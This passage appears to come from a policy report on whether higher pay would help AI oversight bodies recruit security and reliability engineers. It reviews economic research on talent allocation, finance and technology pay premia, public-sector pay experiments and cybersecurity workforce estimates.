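An oversight body cannot recover its costs in this way. If a better engineer helps it catch a dangerous model before release, the benefit may be enormous, but the body earns no revenue from it with which to pay the engineer.

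### The argument that talent is misallocated

*The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) argues that able people choose the work with the highest private returns, even when other work would be much more useful to society. It contrasts entrepreneurs, who improve technology, with rent seekers, who mainly take wealth from others. Three things attract talent to a sector: a large market, the chance to apply one's ability on a large scale, and a contract that lets people keep much of what they produce. Employers that pay everyone of the same rank alike, as government pay scales generally do, tend to repel talented people.

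Talent can be misallocated even when every sector is productive. In one version of the model, each sector's ablest entrepreneur sets its rate of progress. It would be best for the ablest person to work in one sector and the second-ablest in the other. Instead, both choose the sector where they can run larger firms, even though the second-ablest person adds nothing to progress there. By the same reasoning, an engineer who is the two-hundredth best at a cloud company might do more good as the best at an oversight body.

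Murphy and colleagues' evidence is weak. They compared economic growth in 91 countries between 1970 and 1985 with what university students were studying in 1970. An extra 10 percentage points of students in engineering was associated with growth about 0.5 points a year faster, and an extra 10 points in law with growth about 0.3 points slower, though the law result was not statistically significant. When they controlled for investment, schooling, government spending and revolutions, the link with engineering disappeared in the full sample. In the 55 countries with more than 10,000 students, the link remained but was not quite statistically significant. They also classified people by degree, so an engineering graduate who runs a trading firm's servers counts as productive talent.

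*Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016) gives a more specific reason why finance might pay too much. In its model, bankers create a surplus and traders help their firm take a larger share of it from other firms. Firms bid for traders partly to defend themselves, and traders earn more than bankers as a result. Engineers who make a trading firm's systems slightly faster than a rival's may be in a similar position, since much of what one firm gains the other loses.

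The obvious reply is that most reliability and security engineers in finance and technology do something quite different. They keep card payments working, protect savings from thieves and defend cloud services that hospitals and governments use. Murphy and colleagues themselves call their sharp division between productive work and rent seeking exaggerated. When a bank's systems fail, its customers bear part of the loss, so the bank may even employ too few of these engineers from the public's point of view. (Security engineers inside AI companies are a harder case, because they may also help those companies move faster.)

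This reply refutes the claim that private security work is wasted, but a weaker version of the argument still holds. A bank has good reason to pay for its own protection because it bears much of the loss itself. Almost all the benefit of an oversight body's work goes to other people, so the market supports it far less. The case for moving an engineer from one to the other then depends on how much one more person would add in each place, which none of these models can measure.

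Even so, a government should not necessarily match private pay. *Managerial talent, motivation, and self-selection into public management* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2010) finds that when demand for public services is not too high, it is efficient for many of the most able managers to work in the private sector, and raising public pay to private levels is not cost-efficient. Because this result concerns managers across a whole public sector, it is a good argument against a general raise but gives little reason not to pay a few dozen engineers more.

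### Predictions that data could refute

If the sorting model is right, engineers who leave an oversight body should be more skilled than those who stay, as measured by performance ratings or outside job offers. Departures should also rise when the gap between company and public pay widens. PBS has reported such a pattern in banking, where regulators move to Wall Street in booms and bankers return to government in bad times. If quit rates were similar in good and bad years, and leavers were no more skilled than stayers, that would be strong evidence against the model.

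A large raise would help show how d varies. If d follows the exponential distribution, raising pay from $195,000 to $250,000 should double the number of willing engineers among those who could earn $400,000. If instead 3 percent of them would accept almost any cut and the rest would accept none, the raise should attract no more of them, and the body would do better to spend the money on finding the 3 percent.

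If firm size explains engineers' pay, that pay, valued on the day of the offer, should rise and fall with the value of the companies that employ them. Chief executives' pay has followed this pattern. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that between 2007 and 2009 average firm value fell 17 percent and executive pay fell 28 percent, and that both rose by about a fifth over the next two years. If engineers' pay stayed high through a long fall in technology companies' value, scarcity of skill would be a better explanation than company size.

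*Escaping Pay for Performance* (2026) reports that after a reform tied regulators' pay to performance, those who left had better outside options and weaker attachment to public work. The simplest sorting model predicts instead that such pay should help a government keep its ablest staff. Performance pay had led the regulators who left to work harder, which raised what companies might pay them. It had also made their income less predictable and their workplace more competitive, and they distrusted the evaluations. The rule g ≥ (1 − d) × p treats d as fixed, but an oversight body that copies company bonuses may lower d while it raises g.

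## Studies that follow engineers' careers

If the sorting model is right, the most able engineers should work where pay rises fastest with ability. Economists have tested this most carefully in finance, where pay has risen greatly since the 1980s. They agree that finance pays more than other industries but disagree about whether the higher pay attracts more able people. Research on AI careers has mostly followed scientists who publish papers. Many of these scientists move from universities to companies, and very few people with new doctorates go into government.

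### Whether finance gets better engineers for its money

Engineering schools in France admit most students by their rank in a national exam, which involves more than 80 hours of tests over three weeks. Célérier and Vallée (2015), in *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, used admission to these schools as a measure of ability. They sorted the schools into ten groups by selectivity and compared graduates' pay in 15 surveys between 1983 and 2011, which averaged about 30,800 engineers each. Engineers in finance earned 25 percent more than other engineers. Each step up in selectivity raised pay by 6.5 percent in finance and 2 percent elsewhere.

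In simplified form, their equation is:

log(pay) = a + b × ability + c × finance + d × ability × finance

"Finance" is 1 for people who work in finance and 0 for everyone else. Without the last term, c is the average finance premium, 25 percent. With it, d measures how much faster pay rises with ability in finance, and c drops to 2.4 percent, which is not statistically significant. The 2.4 percent applies only at the zero point of the ability scale, so it does not mean that finance pays the same as other industries. The most selective schools are nine steps above the least selective, and finance pays about 4.4 percent extra for each step. If the premium is close to zero at the bottom, it is nearly 50 percent at the top.

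Célérier and Vallée conclude that banks compete hard for able people. In the published version (2019), they add that in finance, more than elsewhere, ability leads to larger projects and larger projects raise pay. The reward for ability was even higher among graduates working abroad, where their schools' networks are probably weaker, which suggests that contacts alone don't explain why graduates of top schools earn more. The main weakness is that the surveys didn't track individuals, so Célérier and Vallée had to link responses across surveys by matching details such as parents' occupations and years of birth.

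Swedish records suggest the opposite. Until 2007 Sweden required young men to take military aptitude tests, usually at 18 or 19, before most had chosen a career. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2022) matched the scores to employment and tax records from 1990 to 2017. Average pay in finance was about 20 percent above that in other private industries in 1990 and about 70 percent above it in 2014. Finance workers scored more than a third of a standard deviation above other private-sector workers, but their lead stayed flat or shrank. Finance employed a roughly constant share of the workforce, so if banks had been paying for ability, abler recruits should have replaced less able staff and raised the average score.

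Pay rose in almost all of the 30 most common finance occupations, including secretaries and doorkeepers. Böhm and colleagues estimate that ability and education explain at most 20 percent of the increase in relative pay, and that up to half came from rent sharing, in which firms pass on part of their unusually high profits to staff. A security engineer at a bank may therefore earn more than an equally good one at a manufacturer because the bank is more profitable.

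Higher pay should still have attracted better applicants. Böhm and colleagues suggest two reasons it did not. Most people who work in finance enter it by age 30, and family and local contacts seem to help them get in.

*Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?* (Shu, 2016) studies MIT science and engineering majors who graduated between 2006 and 2008, just before or during the financial crisis. About 8.8 percent went straight into finance. A student whose grades were one standard deviation higher was 44 percent less likely to do so, and better grades also predicted more patents later. Shu found a similar pattern among 462 top performers from 82 universities in a mathematics competition. Her evidence suggests that research rewards deep knowledge of one subject, whereas finance rewards general analytical ability and social skills.

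These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Célérier and Vallée measured how much finance pays for ability, while Shu and the Swedish team measured who goes to work in finance. Finance could pay exceptional engineers far more and still hire few of them. The French exam also distinguishes between people at the very top, many of whom would probably all get the highest mark on the Swedish test, which 4 percent of men receive.

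The French and Swedish findings conflict on who gets the finance pay premium. In France it went mainly to the ablest engineers, but in Sweden the increase in finance pay was not steadily larger for abler workers. The Swedish study better represents finance as a whole because it covers every occupation. The French study is probably more relevant to the few outstanding engineers employers compete hardest to hire.

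Technology companies have attracted many more top engineers than finance has. Among Swedish engineering graduates with the highest cognitive score, the share entering finance rose from about 1 percent in 1990 to 3 percent in 2014. The share entering the IT industry rose from under 10 percent to about 20 percent, while manufacturing's share fell from about 30 to 15 percent. *Careers in Finance* (2026) examines whether finance has drawn talent from other industries, using earnings over a whole career. It reports that the premium for a career in asset management or investment banking has shrunk across generations, particularly relative to high tech, and that people starting work treat finance and high tech as substitutes. For an oversight body hiring engineers, technology companies are probably stronger competitors than banks.

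The evidence on when people leave science and engineering is mixed. In 2014, Shu found LinkedIn profiles for 676 of the MIT graduates, who had left college at least six years earlier. Nearly 90 percent of those who had started in science and engineering, including software, still worked in those fields, and under 5 percent had switched to finance. But Marin and Vona (2023) found that the shift of scientists, engineers and mathematicians into finance was strongest among experienced workers. Shu's follow-up of six to eight years may be too short to capture those later moves. The timing matters to oversight bodies because most of their senior recruits will already have careers elsewhere.

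None of this research measures what governments lost. Böhm and colleagues left public employees out of their main sample, and Shu had no separate category for government jobs.

### AI researchers who leave universities

Academic papers list their authors' employers, so a database of papers can serve as a rough career record. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) traced each author's affiliations across 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. They concentrated on researchers whose work they could observe over five years. About 10 percent of the researchers in their career analysis moved from a university to industry.

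To find out who moves, they used a survival model, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. It estimates the chance that a researcher who is still at a university will leave this year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b × x)

The first term on the right is a baseline chance of leaving, x is a trait such as the number of citations, and b measures how strongly that trait is related to leaving. If b is 0.7, one extra unit of x roughly doubles the chance of leaving, because e^0.7 is about 2. Researchers who worked on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, were more likely to leave, and so were those with more citations.

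This fits the sorting model but does not establish that pay was the reason. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data, and they point out that deep learning researchers may also join companies for the data and computing power that universities cannot afford. The study also grouped government agencies, including those that might oversee AI, with universities as non-industry employers, so a researcher who left Stanford for NIST would not have counted as moving. Someone who joined a company and stopped publishing would have disappeared from the data.

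A later study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used a different database and again found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations, according to *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier's website. This ratio compares two extremes, and the number of young researchers who leave depends on the rate at which veterans do. If one veteran in 10,000 leaves each year, then one in 100 of the younger group does, but if one veteran in 1,000 leaves, then one in ten of the younger group does.

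### How many new doctorates go into government

Three recent sets of figures put the share of new doctorate recipients going into government at 2 or 3 percent. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from the Stanford University institute HAI, covers AI doctorates in the United States and Canada. It relies on the Taulbee Survey, in which the Computing Research Association asks university departments where their graduates went. The association's own latest figures, the second source, are a year newer and cover all of computing. The third source is *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, a table from NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, which surveys the graduates themselves.

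| Source | New doctorates | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI, US and Canada, 2024 | 2.0% | 62.8% |
| NCSES | Computer science, US, 2024 | 1.8% | 66.4% |
| Computing Research Association | All computing, US, 2025 | 2.9% | 61.7% |

These percentages represent very few people. Stanford HAI describes a gradual rise in the government's share of AI doctorates from a low of 0.7 percent in 2021, but judging by its counts, this was a rise from two people to nine. A single new fellowship scheme could double that number. The NCSES percentages for computer science work out to about 15 people.

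The two figures agree closely even though the surveys have different gaps, which is reassuring. The Computing Research Association did not know the outcomes of 578 of the 2,093 people who earned US doctorates, and its 2.9 percent is 44 of the remaining 1,515. The NCSES figure covers only graduates with definite jobs and excludes those going on to postdoctoral training. Over 90 percent of new doctoral graduates answer the NCSES survey, whereas an average of 73 percent of US institutions respond to the Association's Taulbee Survey, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

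Low pay is only one possible reason for the small share who joined government. About 64 percent of new computer science PhD graduates whose residency status universities reported in 2025 were not US residents, and many government jobs are closed to them. If the same proportion applied to the 1,515 people with known outcomes, and all 44 who joined government were residents, then government hired about 8 percent of the residents. Higher pay would not help government hire the others for those jobs unless the citizenship rules changed.

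Industry's share is less stable than the government's. Stanford HAI reports that all the growth in AI doctorates between 2022 and 2024 went to academia, and argues that this challenges talk of a brain drain. But the change may not last. In the newer Taulbee figures, which cover computing as a whole, industry's share fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then recovered to 61.4 percent in 2025.

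### Where departing government staff go

About 20,000 technology workers left US federal agencies in 2025, a year of mass layoffs, according to Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). In January 2026, Axios' *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge* (2026) reported that there was no data on exactly where the more than 300,000 people who had left the federal government were working. Some had joined companies, but many were unemployed or had taken lower-paid jobs.

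The closest evidence comes from the workforce data company Revelio Labs (2025), which looked at people who had left federal jobs before the 2025 cuts, excluding those who retired or became full-time carers. Many became self-employed. Amazon and the consultancy Booz Allen were among the top private employers, and universities and defence contractors also hired a notable share. For people who left more recently, Revelio Labs' *Trump's Cuts to Federal Workers Are Reshaping Washington* highlights universities, state and local governments, and self-employment as destinations.

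Both analyses cover every occupation, so they may describe lawyers and administrators better than security engineers. The destinations also don't clearly separate public from private work, because an engineer who leaves an agency for Booz Allen may keep defending that agency's systems as a contractor, probably at a higher cost to the taxpayer.

Layoffs are a poor test of the sorting model because people who have just lost their jobs may take whatever work is available. Lower pay among former federal engineers would not show that they were less able than those who stayed.

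None of these figures include moves in the other direction, from AI companies into government. Doctoral surveys record only a person's first job, and the studies based on academic papers cannot separate government from universities.

### How far the results apply to reliability and security engineers

None of these studies follows reliability or security engineers as a group. The doctoral figures are the least useful for judging where these engineers go, because most of their jobs don't require a doctorate. An oversight body could attract hardly any new PhD graduates and still recruit good engineers from software companies, banks or the armed forces.

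Companies are probably less efficient at picking out the best engineers than the results on AI researchers suggest. Célérier and Vallée argue that employers compete hardest where ability is easy to observe and useful to any firm. Reliability and security skills are useful to any firm, but outsiders find them harder to judge. A company can read a scientist's papers and count the citations, whereas a reliability engineer's best work may be preventing an outage. Oversight bodies may therefore have a better chance of finding excellent engineers whom companies have overlooked, provided their own interviewers can recognise them.

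In the French data, pay in finance rose most steeply with ability in front-office jobs, such as trading, and less in back-office and support departments. Reliability engineers at a retail bank usually work in those departments. Those at a cloud company or a frontier AI company build and run the product itself, so their pay may rise much faster with skill.

The Swedish results probably apply most widely, because Böhm and colleagues found higher pay in both support and specialist jobs. If AI companies also share large profits or investors' money with all their staff, part of the pay gap between AI companies and oversight bodies reflects the employer's wealth rather than the engineer's ability. An oversight body that pays half as much would then not necessarily get engineers who are half as good. But AI companies may select people more rigorously than Swedish banks did, in which case their higher-paid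 engineers would also be more able.

Swedish registers could help settle this, since they record each person's employer, occupation and pay. Researchers could use them to follow computing staff between government agencies and companies, and to compare the test scores of those who leave with the scores of those who stay.

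## Experiments and sudden changes in public pay

The most direct way to learn whether pay determines who takes a public job is to advertise the same job at different salaries and see who applies. Economists have done this, or something close to it, with community workers in poorer countries. The best evidence on skilled American staff comes from sudden raises at two federal agencies, but it is weaker because the published figures include no similar group whose pay stayed the same.

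### One job at two salaries

In 2011 Mexico's federal government set out to hire 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest municipalities and report which public services were missing. The programme randomly assigned one of two monthly salaries to each of the 106 places where it recruited (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013, *Strengthening State Capabilities*). Sixty-five places advertised 5,000 pesos, then about $500, and 41 advertised 3,750. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the two groups of applicants was probably due to the salary.

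The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam on reasoning, personality and motivation. Those who had seen the higher salary scored 0.19 standard deviations better on the reasoning test and had earned about 820 pesos more a month in their previous jobs. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service, but about 51 percent of them had done charity work in the past year, compared with 60 percent of the others. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign overall that higher pay attracted less motivated people. That is a reasonable reading, but it relies heavily on what applicants said about themselves.

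The programme then chose eligible applicants at random and offered them jobs. At 3,750 pesos, 42.9 percent accepted, and at 5,000 pesos the rate was 15.1 percentage points higher. Outright refusals barely differed between the two salaries. Most of the gap came from applicants in the lower-salary group whom recruiters could no longer reach when they called three to four weeks after the exam. Some of them may have found other work or lost interest.

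Dal Bó and colleagues combined the two effects into an elasticity of labour supply, which is the percentage increase in recruits for each 1 percent increase in pay. The higher salary raised applications by 26.3 percent and the acceptance rate by 35.2 percent:

1.263 × 1.352 ≈ 1.71

A 33 percent raise therefore produced about 71 percent more recruits, an elasticity of 2.15. But the increase in applications was not statistically significant, and the acceptance rate alone gives an elasticity of only 1.07. Dal Bó and colleagues cite non-experimental estimates from 0.1 to 3.9. One of the lowest comes from a legislated raise for nurses at American veterans' hospitals, where a 10 percent pay increase raised the supply of labour by at most 2 percent.

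Higher pay also made applicants more willing to take jobs far from home. Among applicants whom recruiters reached, about 80 percent accepted a job less than 100 kilometres from home at either salary. When the job was more than 200 kilometres away, acceptance fell to 25 percent at the lower salary but stayed near 80 percent at the higher one. If an oversight body requires engineers to move to Brussels or Washington, higher pay may likewise help most in hiring those who live elsewhere.

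### Whether higher pay puts off motivated people

Some officials worry that good pay attracts people who care about money and discourages those who care about the work. An experiment in Uganda supports this concern. The development charity BRAC was recruiting part-time health promoters, who visit households to give health advice and earn money by selling them goods such as soap and cooking oil. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, varied what villagers heard about earnings from the same job. Some leaflets gave the most that existing promoters made in a month, 200,000 shillings (about $59), some gave the least, 7,000 shillings (about $2), and others gave a figure in between.

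The highest figure attracted three applicants per post and the lowest attracted two, but many of the extra applicants were less interested in health work. In her doctoral thesis, *Essays in Development Economics* (2015), Deserranno reports that when she let recruits donate privately to a health charity, those from high-pay villages gave 55 percent less than those from low-pay ones. They also did fewer of the pre- and postnatal checks that were a main part of the job, according to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*. After two years they were 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Disappointment may explain some of this, since most must have earned far less than the leaflet led them to hope. The effect on quitting shrank by 40 percent when Deserranno controlled for motivation, so motivation seems to explain part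 of it.

In Zambia the outcome was much better. When the government created a new civil service post for rural health workers, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues randomly assigned 48 districts to one of two recruitment posters (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, 2020). One emphasised serving the community, and the other promotion to better-paid jobs such as nursing. Neither mentioned a salary. All recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied and been chosen.

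The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results. They were somewhat less committed to the community on average, though the difference could be due to chance. Among the most able applicants, commitment was equally high under both posters, and the hiring panels mostly chose able people. Being one of the three most skilled applicants for a post raised the chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for being one of the three most committed. Recruits from the career districts made 29 percent more household visits, and the share of underweight young children was 25 percent lower in the areas they served.

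Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which able people have better alternatives, so a very able person who applies for a modestly paid public job must care about the work. The pay-cut rule from the economic models above implies the same. An employer that picks the most able applicants therefore also gets motivated ones.

### Why Uganda was different

Deserranno's explanation is that pay affects motivation when people know little about a job and use the salary to guess what it involves. Villagers who read the high figure were more likely to think that promoters did the job for money. This was a reasonable inference, because promoters earned money only from sales. The post in Zambia was also new, but the promised rewards were promotions within the health service, which would not make it look like a sales job.

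BRAC also had fewer applicants to choose from, with two or three per post, while the Zambian panels interviewed nearly five per post and Mexico's programme had more than six. BRAC could therefore do less to screen out people who had come for the money. Deserranno also notes that education and income varied little among the women BRAC recruited, so higher pay was less likely to attract more capable people with better alternatives.

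Two other experiments in Africa suggest that financial rewards need not drive out motivation. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, found that financial incentives for agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone worked with limited crowding out, although changes to recruitment brought no clear benefit. In Rwanda, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) advertised teaching jobs with either fixed or performance pay, then unexpectedly reassigned the contracts by school. This let their study, *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, separate the effect on who applied from the effect on how hard teachers worked. By the second year, the extra effort under performance pay was worth 0.16 standard deviations. Both studies tested rewards for results, so they are only indirect evidence on higher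 salaries.

An oversight body is in a better position than BRAC because it publishes its salaries and software engineers already know roughly what security or reliability work involves. Even after a raise, its pay would also be well below what a frontier AI company offers, so few people would see the job as a way to get rich.

### What recruitment messages can do

The police department in Chattanooga, Tennessee, tested recruitment messages without changing pay. It sent postcards to nearly 10,000 of about 22,000 households, each with one of four messages chosen at random. Linos (2018) found in *More Than Public Service* that the two messages about serving the public had no effect. The other two, about the challenge of the job or a long-term career, tripled the application rate with no visible loss of applicant quality. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Changing Police Recruitment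 Messages Attracts a Larger and More Diverse Applicant Pool*, Linos argues that a message works when it gives people realistic information that is new to them and matters to them. Most people already know that police officers serve the public, and anyone drawn by that has probably considered applying.

These results rest on just 73 applicants. If each message went to the same number of households, then going by the reported rates, about 27 applicants came from the 12,000 households without a postcard, 11 from the 5,000 that got a service message and 34 from the 5,000 that got one of the other messages. The campaign cost $4,000 and eight recipients joined the force, which works out to $500 per recruit. About half of the recipients who applied would probably have done so anyway, so a fairer estimate is $1,000 per additional recruit, which is still very cheap.

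Later trials also found that contacting people increases applications, but their results differ on which message works best. In Tacoma, Washington, people who got a recruitment postcard were nearly four times as likely to apply to the police as people who got none, according to the City of Tacoma's *Behavioral Insights* (2024). The People Lab's *All Projects* describes a trial for an early-career fellowship in which the message "Change the system" attracted 50 percent more applications than "Challenge yourself". This is almost the reverse of the Chattanooga result, but the differences were not statistically significant in follow-up years.

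An oversight body could run such a trial for almost nothing. Engineers may already assume that AI testing is useful to the public but not know that it involves containing hostile software or keeping very long evaluations running. But more applications help only if the employer can hold on to the applicants. The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Building the Police Force of Tomorrow* (2019) describes the Chattanooga trial in detail, and the consultancy warns in its main report on police hiring that many eligible candidates drop out during the administrative steps after they apply. Within about a month, Mexico's recruiters lost contact with about a third of the people they had chosen, and security clearance can take much longer than that.

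### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, competes with law firms and banks for lawyers, accountants and examiners, so it resembles an AI oversight body more closely than a rural health service does. In 1999, 14 percent of its staff left, according to NTEU's *Statement to Senate Banking Committee*, testimony from a federal employees' union that was campaigning for higher pay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 1,380 current and 336 former SEC employees. GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2001) reports that inadequate pay was the main reason people left, though staff also complained of limited chances for advancement.

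The SEC had already tried special pay rates and retention bonuses, as GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) describes. In January 2002, a law let it leave the standard federal pay scale and bring its salaries closer to those of other financial regulators, which was known as pay parity. That April, the SEC told Congress that pay parity did not mean paying private-sector salaries, and should not.

Attrition is now much lower. The Block's *Government report* (2022) puts it at 3.8 percent for fiscal year 2020 and 6.4 percent for 2022. But these figures come some twenty years after the union's, and much besides pay changed in that time. The law's effect is hard to isolate even in the first years. The technology boom had ended, so private employers were hiring less. The SEC's budget rose sharply in 2003, and GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) notes that the agency had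 introduced work-life programmes along with pay parity. Attrition also rose between 2020 and 2022, under the new pay system, when workers across the economy were changing jobs. If the job market alone can move attrition by nearly three percentage points, it could account for a good part of any fall after 2002.

GAO surveyed only SEC staff, so its results have no comparison group. A better test would compare SEC lawyers with lawyers at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a banking regulator that already paid more. Both groups faced the same private market, but only the SEC's lawyers got the new pay system. The union testified about FDIC lawyers who wanted to join the SEC but would have had to take a pay cut. Pay parity may therefore have worked partly by making the SEC competitive with other regulators, even if it did little to close the gap with Wall Street.

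### IT staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs

In July 2023 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) raised the pay of its IT and cybersecurity staff by an average of 17 percent, or about $18,000 each. This took their average pay from about $106,000 to $124,000. Federal News Network reported that the department estimated the gap with similar industry jobs at 66 percent. If that means companies paid 66 percent more than the VA did before the raise, they paid about $176,000, and the raise closed roughly a quarter of the gap.

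Recruitment figures barely changed after the raise. The department had reached about 97 percent of its hiring target for IT specialists when the raise took effect, according to Federal Times' *IT workers at VA get 17% pay boost to narrow gap* (2023). Six months later, a workforce dashboard from the VA (2024) showed 7,554 IT specialists, or 97.2 percent of the target. The department had little room to improve on this measure, which also does not show whether the new recruits were better.

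Federal News Network's *VA's IT shop boosts retention through higher pay, more flexible schedules* reports that attrition in late 2023 was nearly 10 percent lower than a year earlier. If that is a relative fall, such as from 6 percent to 5.4 percent, about 45 fewer people a year left a workforce of 7,500. The raises cost about $135 million a year, or about $3 million for each departure avoided. The cost per departure could be lower if the starting rate was above 6 percent, which is only an assumption. It could also be higher, because job cuts at technology companies and the department's more flexible schedules may explain some of the fall in attrition.

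According to CIO Dive, 99 percent of the department's IT staff received the raise, so there is no comparison group inside the department. IT specialists at other federal agencies could serve as one, because the VA was the first agency to adopt the new rate. Homeland Security's special pay system for cyber staff has been audited but has no comparison group either. In Federal News Network's *House VA Committee leader demands 'airtight case' for VA IT employees*, a senior Republican questions whether so many people could all be the hard-to-keep experts the rate was meant for, which is a reasonable objection to any general raise.

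### Raises that leave most of the gap open

The effect of a raise probably depends on whether it brings public pay close to what people could earn elsewhere. The table below compares the Mexican and VA raises with the economic models' example of a government raising an engineer's pay from $195,000 to $250,000. For Mexico, the table uses the average pay in applicants' previous jobs, 4,276 pesos, as the measure of outside pay.

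| Group | Public pay before, as share of outside pay | Public pay after |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican applicants | 88% | 117% |
| VA IT staff | 60% | 70% |
| Engineer who could earn $220,000 | 89% | 114% |
| Engineer who could earn $400,000 | 49% | 63% |
| Engineer who could earn $700,000 | 28% | 36% |

The Mexican result is most relevant to the engineer who could earn $220,000, because in both cases the raise takes public pay from somewhat below what the person could earn elsewhere to somewhat above it. For the engineer who could earn $400,000, an equivalent raise would be from about $351,000 to $468,000, far above any salary the three oversight bodies advertise.

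One Mexican finding suggests that a smaller raise can work. The higher salary of 5,000 pesos doubled the number of applicants who had earned more than 5,500 pesos in their previous job, from about three to six per recruitment site. But only 14 percent of all applicants had a job when they applied, so most would not have had to give up a salary to take the new job, whereas an engineer working at Anthropic would.

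The number of recruits a raise would attract depends heavily on the elasticity used. In the earlier example, an oversight body with fifty posts needed about 17 recruits a year but could expect only ten from engineers able to earn $700,000. Raising pay by 28 percent, to $250,000, would bring in about 16 with the Mexican elasticity of 2.15, nearly enough to fill the posts, but fewer than 11 with 0.2, the highest estimate for the veterans' hospital nurses. The lower figure is probably closer for these engineers. Anyone prepared to give up 72 percent of their pay has already decided that money is not the main consideration, and reducing the pay cut to 64 percent is unlikely to persuade many others.

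The same raise should do more to attract engineers from banks and manufacturers, whose pay is nearer to the government's. It is also unlikely to fill an oversight body with people who care only about money, because such an engineer with a $400,000 offer from a company would still turn down $250,000.

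## Cybersecurity workforce surveys and vacancy counts

Job advertisements and surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that experienced cybersecurity engineers are hard to find, while beginners struggle to get a first job. The most widely quoted estimate of the worldwide shortage, 4.8 million people, suggests a broader problem, but it is based on how many more staff security professionals think their employers need. Many of those employers are not trying to hire.

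### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million

ISC2, a membership organisation that certifies security professionals, surveys practitioners and managers every year. The 4.8 million figure comes from its 2024 study. That study surveyed 15,852 people and estimated the existing workforce at 5.5 million, almost the same as in 2023, according to ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic* (2024).

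ISC2's workforce gap is the number of security staff needed minus the number already at work, or about 4.8 million (10.3 million minus 5.5 million). ISC2 estimated the need by asking respondents how many security staff their organisations needed to be properly secure. It estimated the current workforce from its own data and official statistics.

A hospital with eight security staff and money for eight has no vacancies, but if its security manager thinks it needs fifteen, it adds seven people to the gap. On this measure the world needs 87 percent more security staff than it has. In the same study, a quarter of respondents reported layoffs in their teams and 37 percent reported budget cuts. ASIS International noted that lack of budget had replaced lack of talent as the usual explanation for shortages. An employer that lays off security staff to save money may well be less safe, but it isn't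 looking for recruits.

The 4.8 million figure is a 2024 estimate that ISC2 did not repeat in 2025. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people, explains that ISC2 dropped the estimate because respondents had come to consider skills shortages a bigger problem than staff shortages. The share who said their organisation had the right number of security staff rose from 30 to 34 percent, and the share who said it had too many doubled to 4 percent. The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44 to 59 percent.

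### What CyberSeek counts

CyberSeek is a US jobs data website run by Lightcast, the training and certification provider CompTIA, and an education programme at NIST. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) reports 514,359 job listings between May 2024 and April 2025, up 12 percent on the previous 12 months. They include general computing jobs that require a lot of security skill. NIST's *New CyberSeek Updates Reveal 57,000 Increase in Cybersecurity Job Openings* (2025) calls the extra listings "job openings" in its title, which makes it sound as if half a million posts were vacant at once, although the total covers a full year.

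The number open at one time depends on how long each listing stays up:

jobs open at one time = listings per year × average time open in years

If jobs stay open for an average of 30 days, about 42,000 are open on any given day. At 60 days the number is about 85,000, and even at six months it is only about 257,000.

Much of the annual vacancy count comes from people changing jobs. Suppose a cloud company hires a security engineer from a bank, the bank replaces her with someone from an insurer, and the insurer then needs a replacement too. All three employers post a listing, although the country needs only one more engineer. Staff turnover at British security companies is about 12 percent a year, according to the UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025). At that rate, a US security workforce of 1.2 million would produce about 144,000 vacancies a year even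 if it did not grow.

CyberSeek also publishes a "supply-demand ratio", which was 74 percent in the 2025 release. An older version of its *Cybersecurity Supply/Demand Heat Map* explains that a ratio of 83 percent means there are enough workers for only 83 percent of the jobs employers demand. Those jobs seem to include filled positions as well as vacancies, so the ratio would not mean that employers cannot fill 17 percent of their vacancies. Lightcast's *US Cybersecurity Worker Shortfall Reaches 466,000, CyberSeek™ Data Reveals* (2023) described a ratio of 69 percent as 69 workers for every 100 job openings, but it also counted 1.1 million workers and 663,434 postings, which is 166 workers for every 100 postings. The ratio makes sense only as a share of filled and unfilled jobs together. Adding the reported shortfall of about 466,000 to the 1.1 million workers gives 1.57 million jobs, of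 which the workers fill 70 percent.

### Two governments check the numbers

NCSES, the US statistics centre for science and engineering, commissioned its own estimates of the cybersecurity workforce and found that the total depends almost entirely on who counts as a security worker. NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024) puts the US total at 164,000 under the narrowest definition, which covers one official occupation, and at nearly 3.5 million under the broadest, which covers nine.

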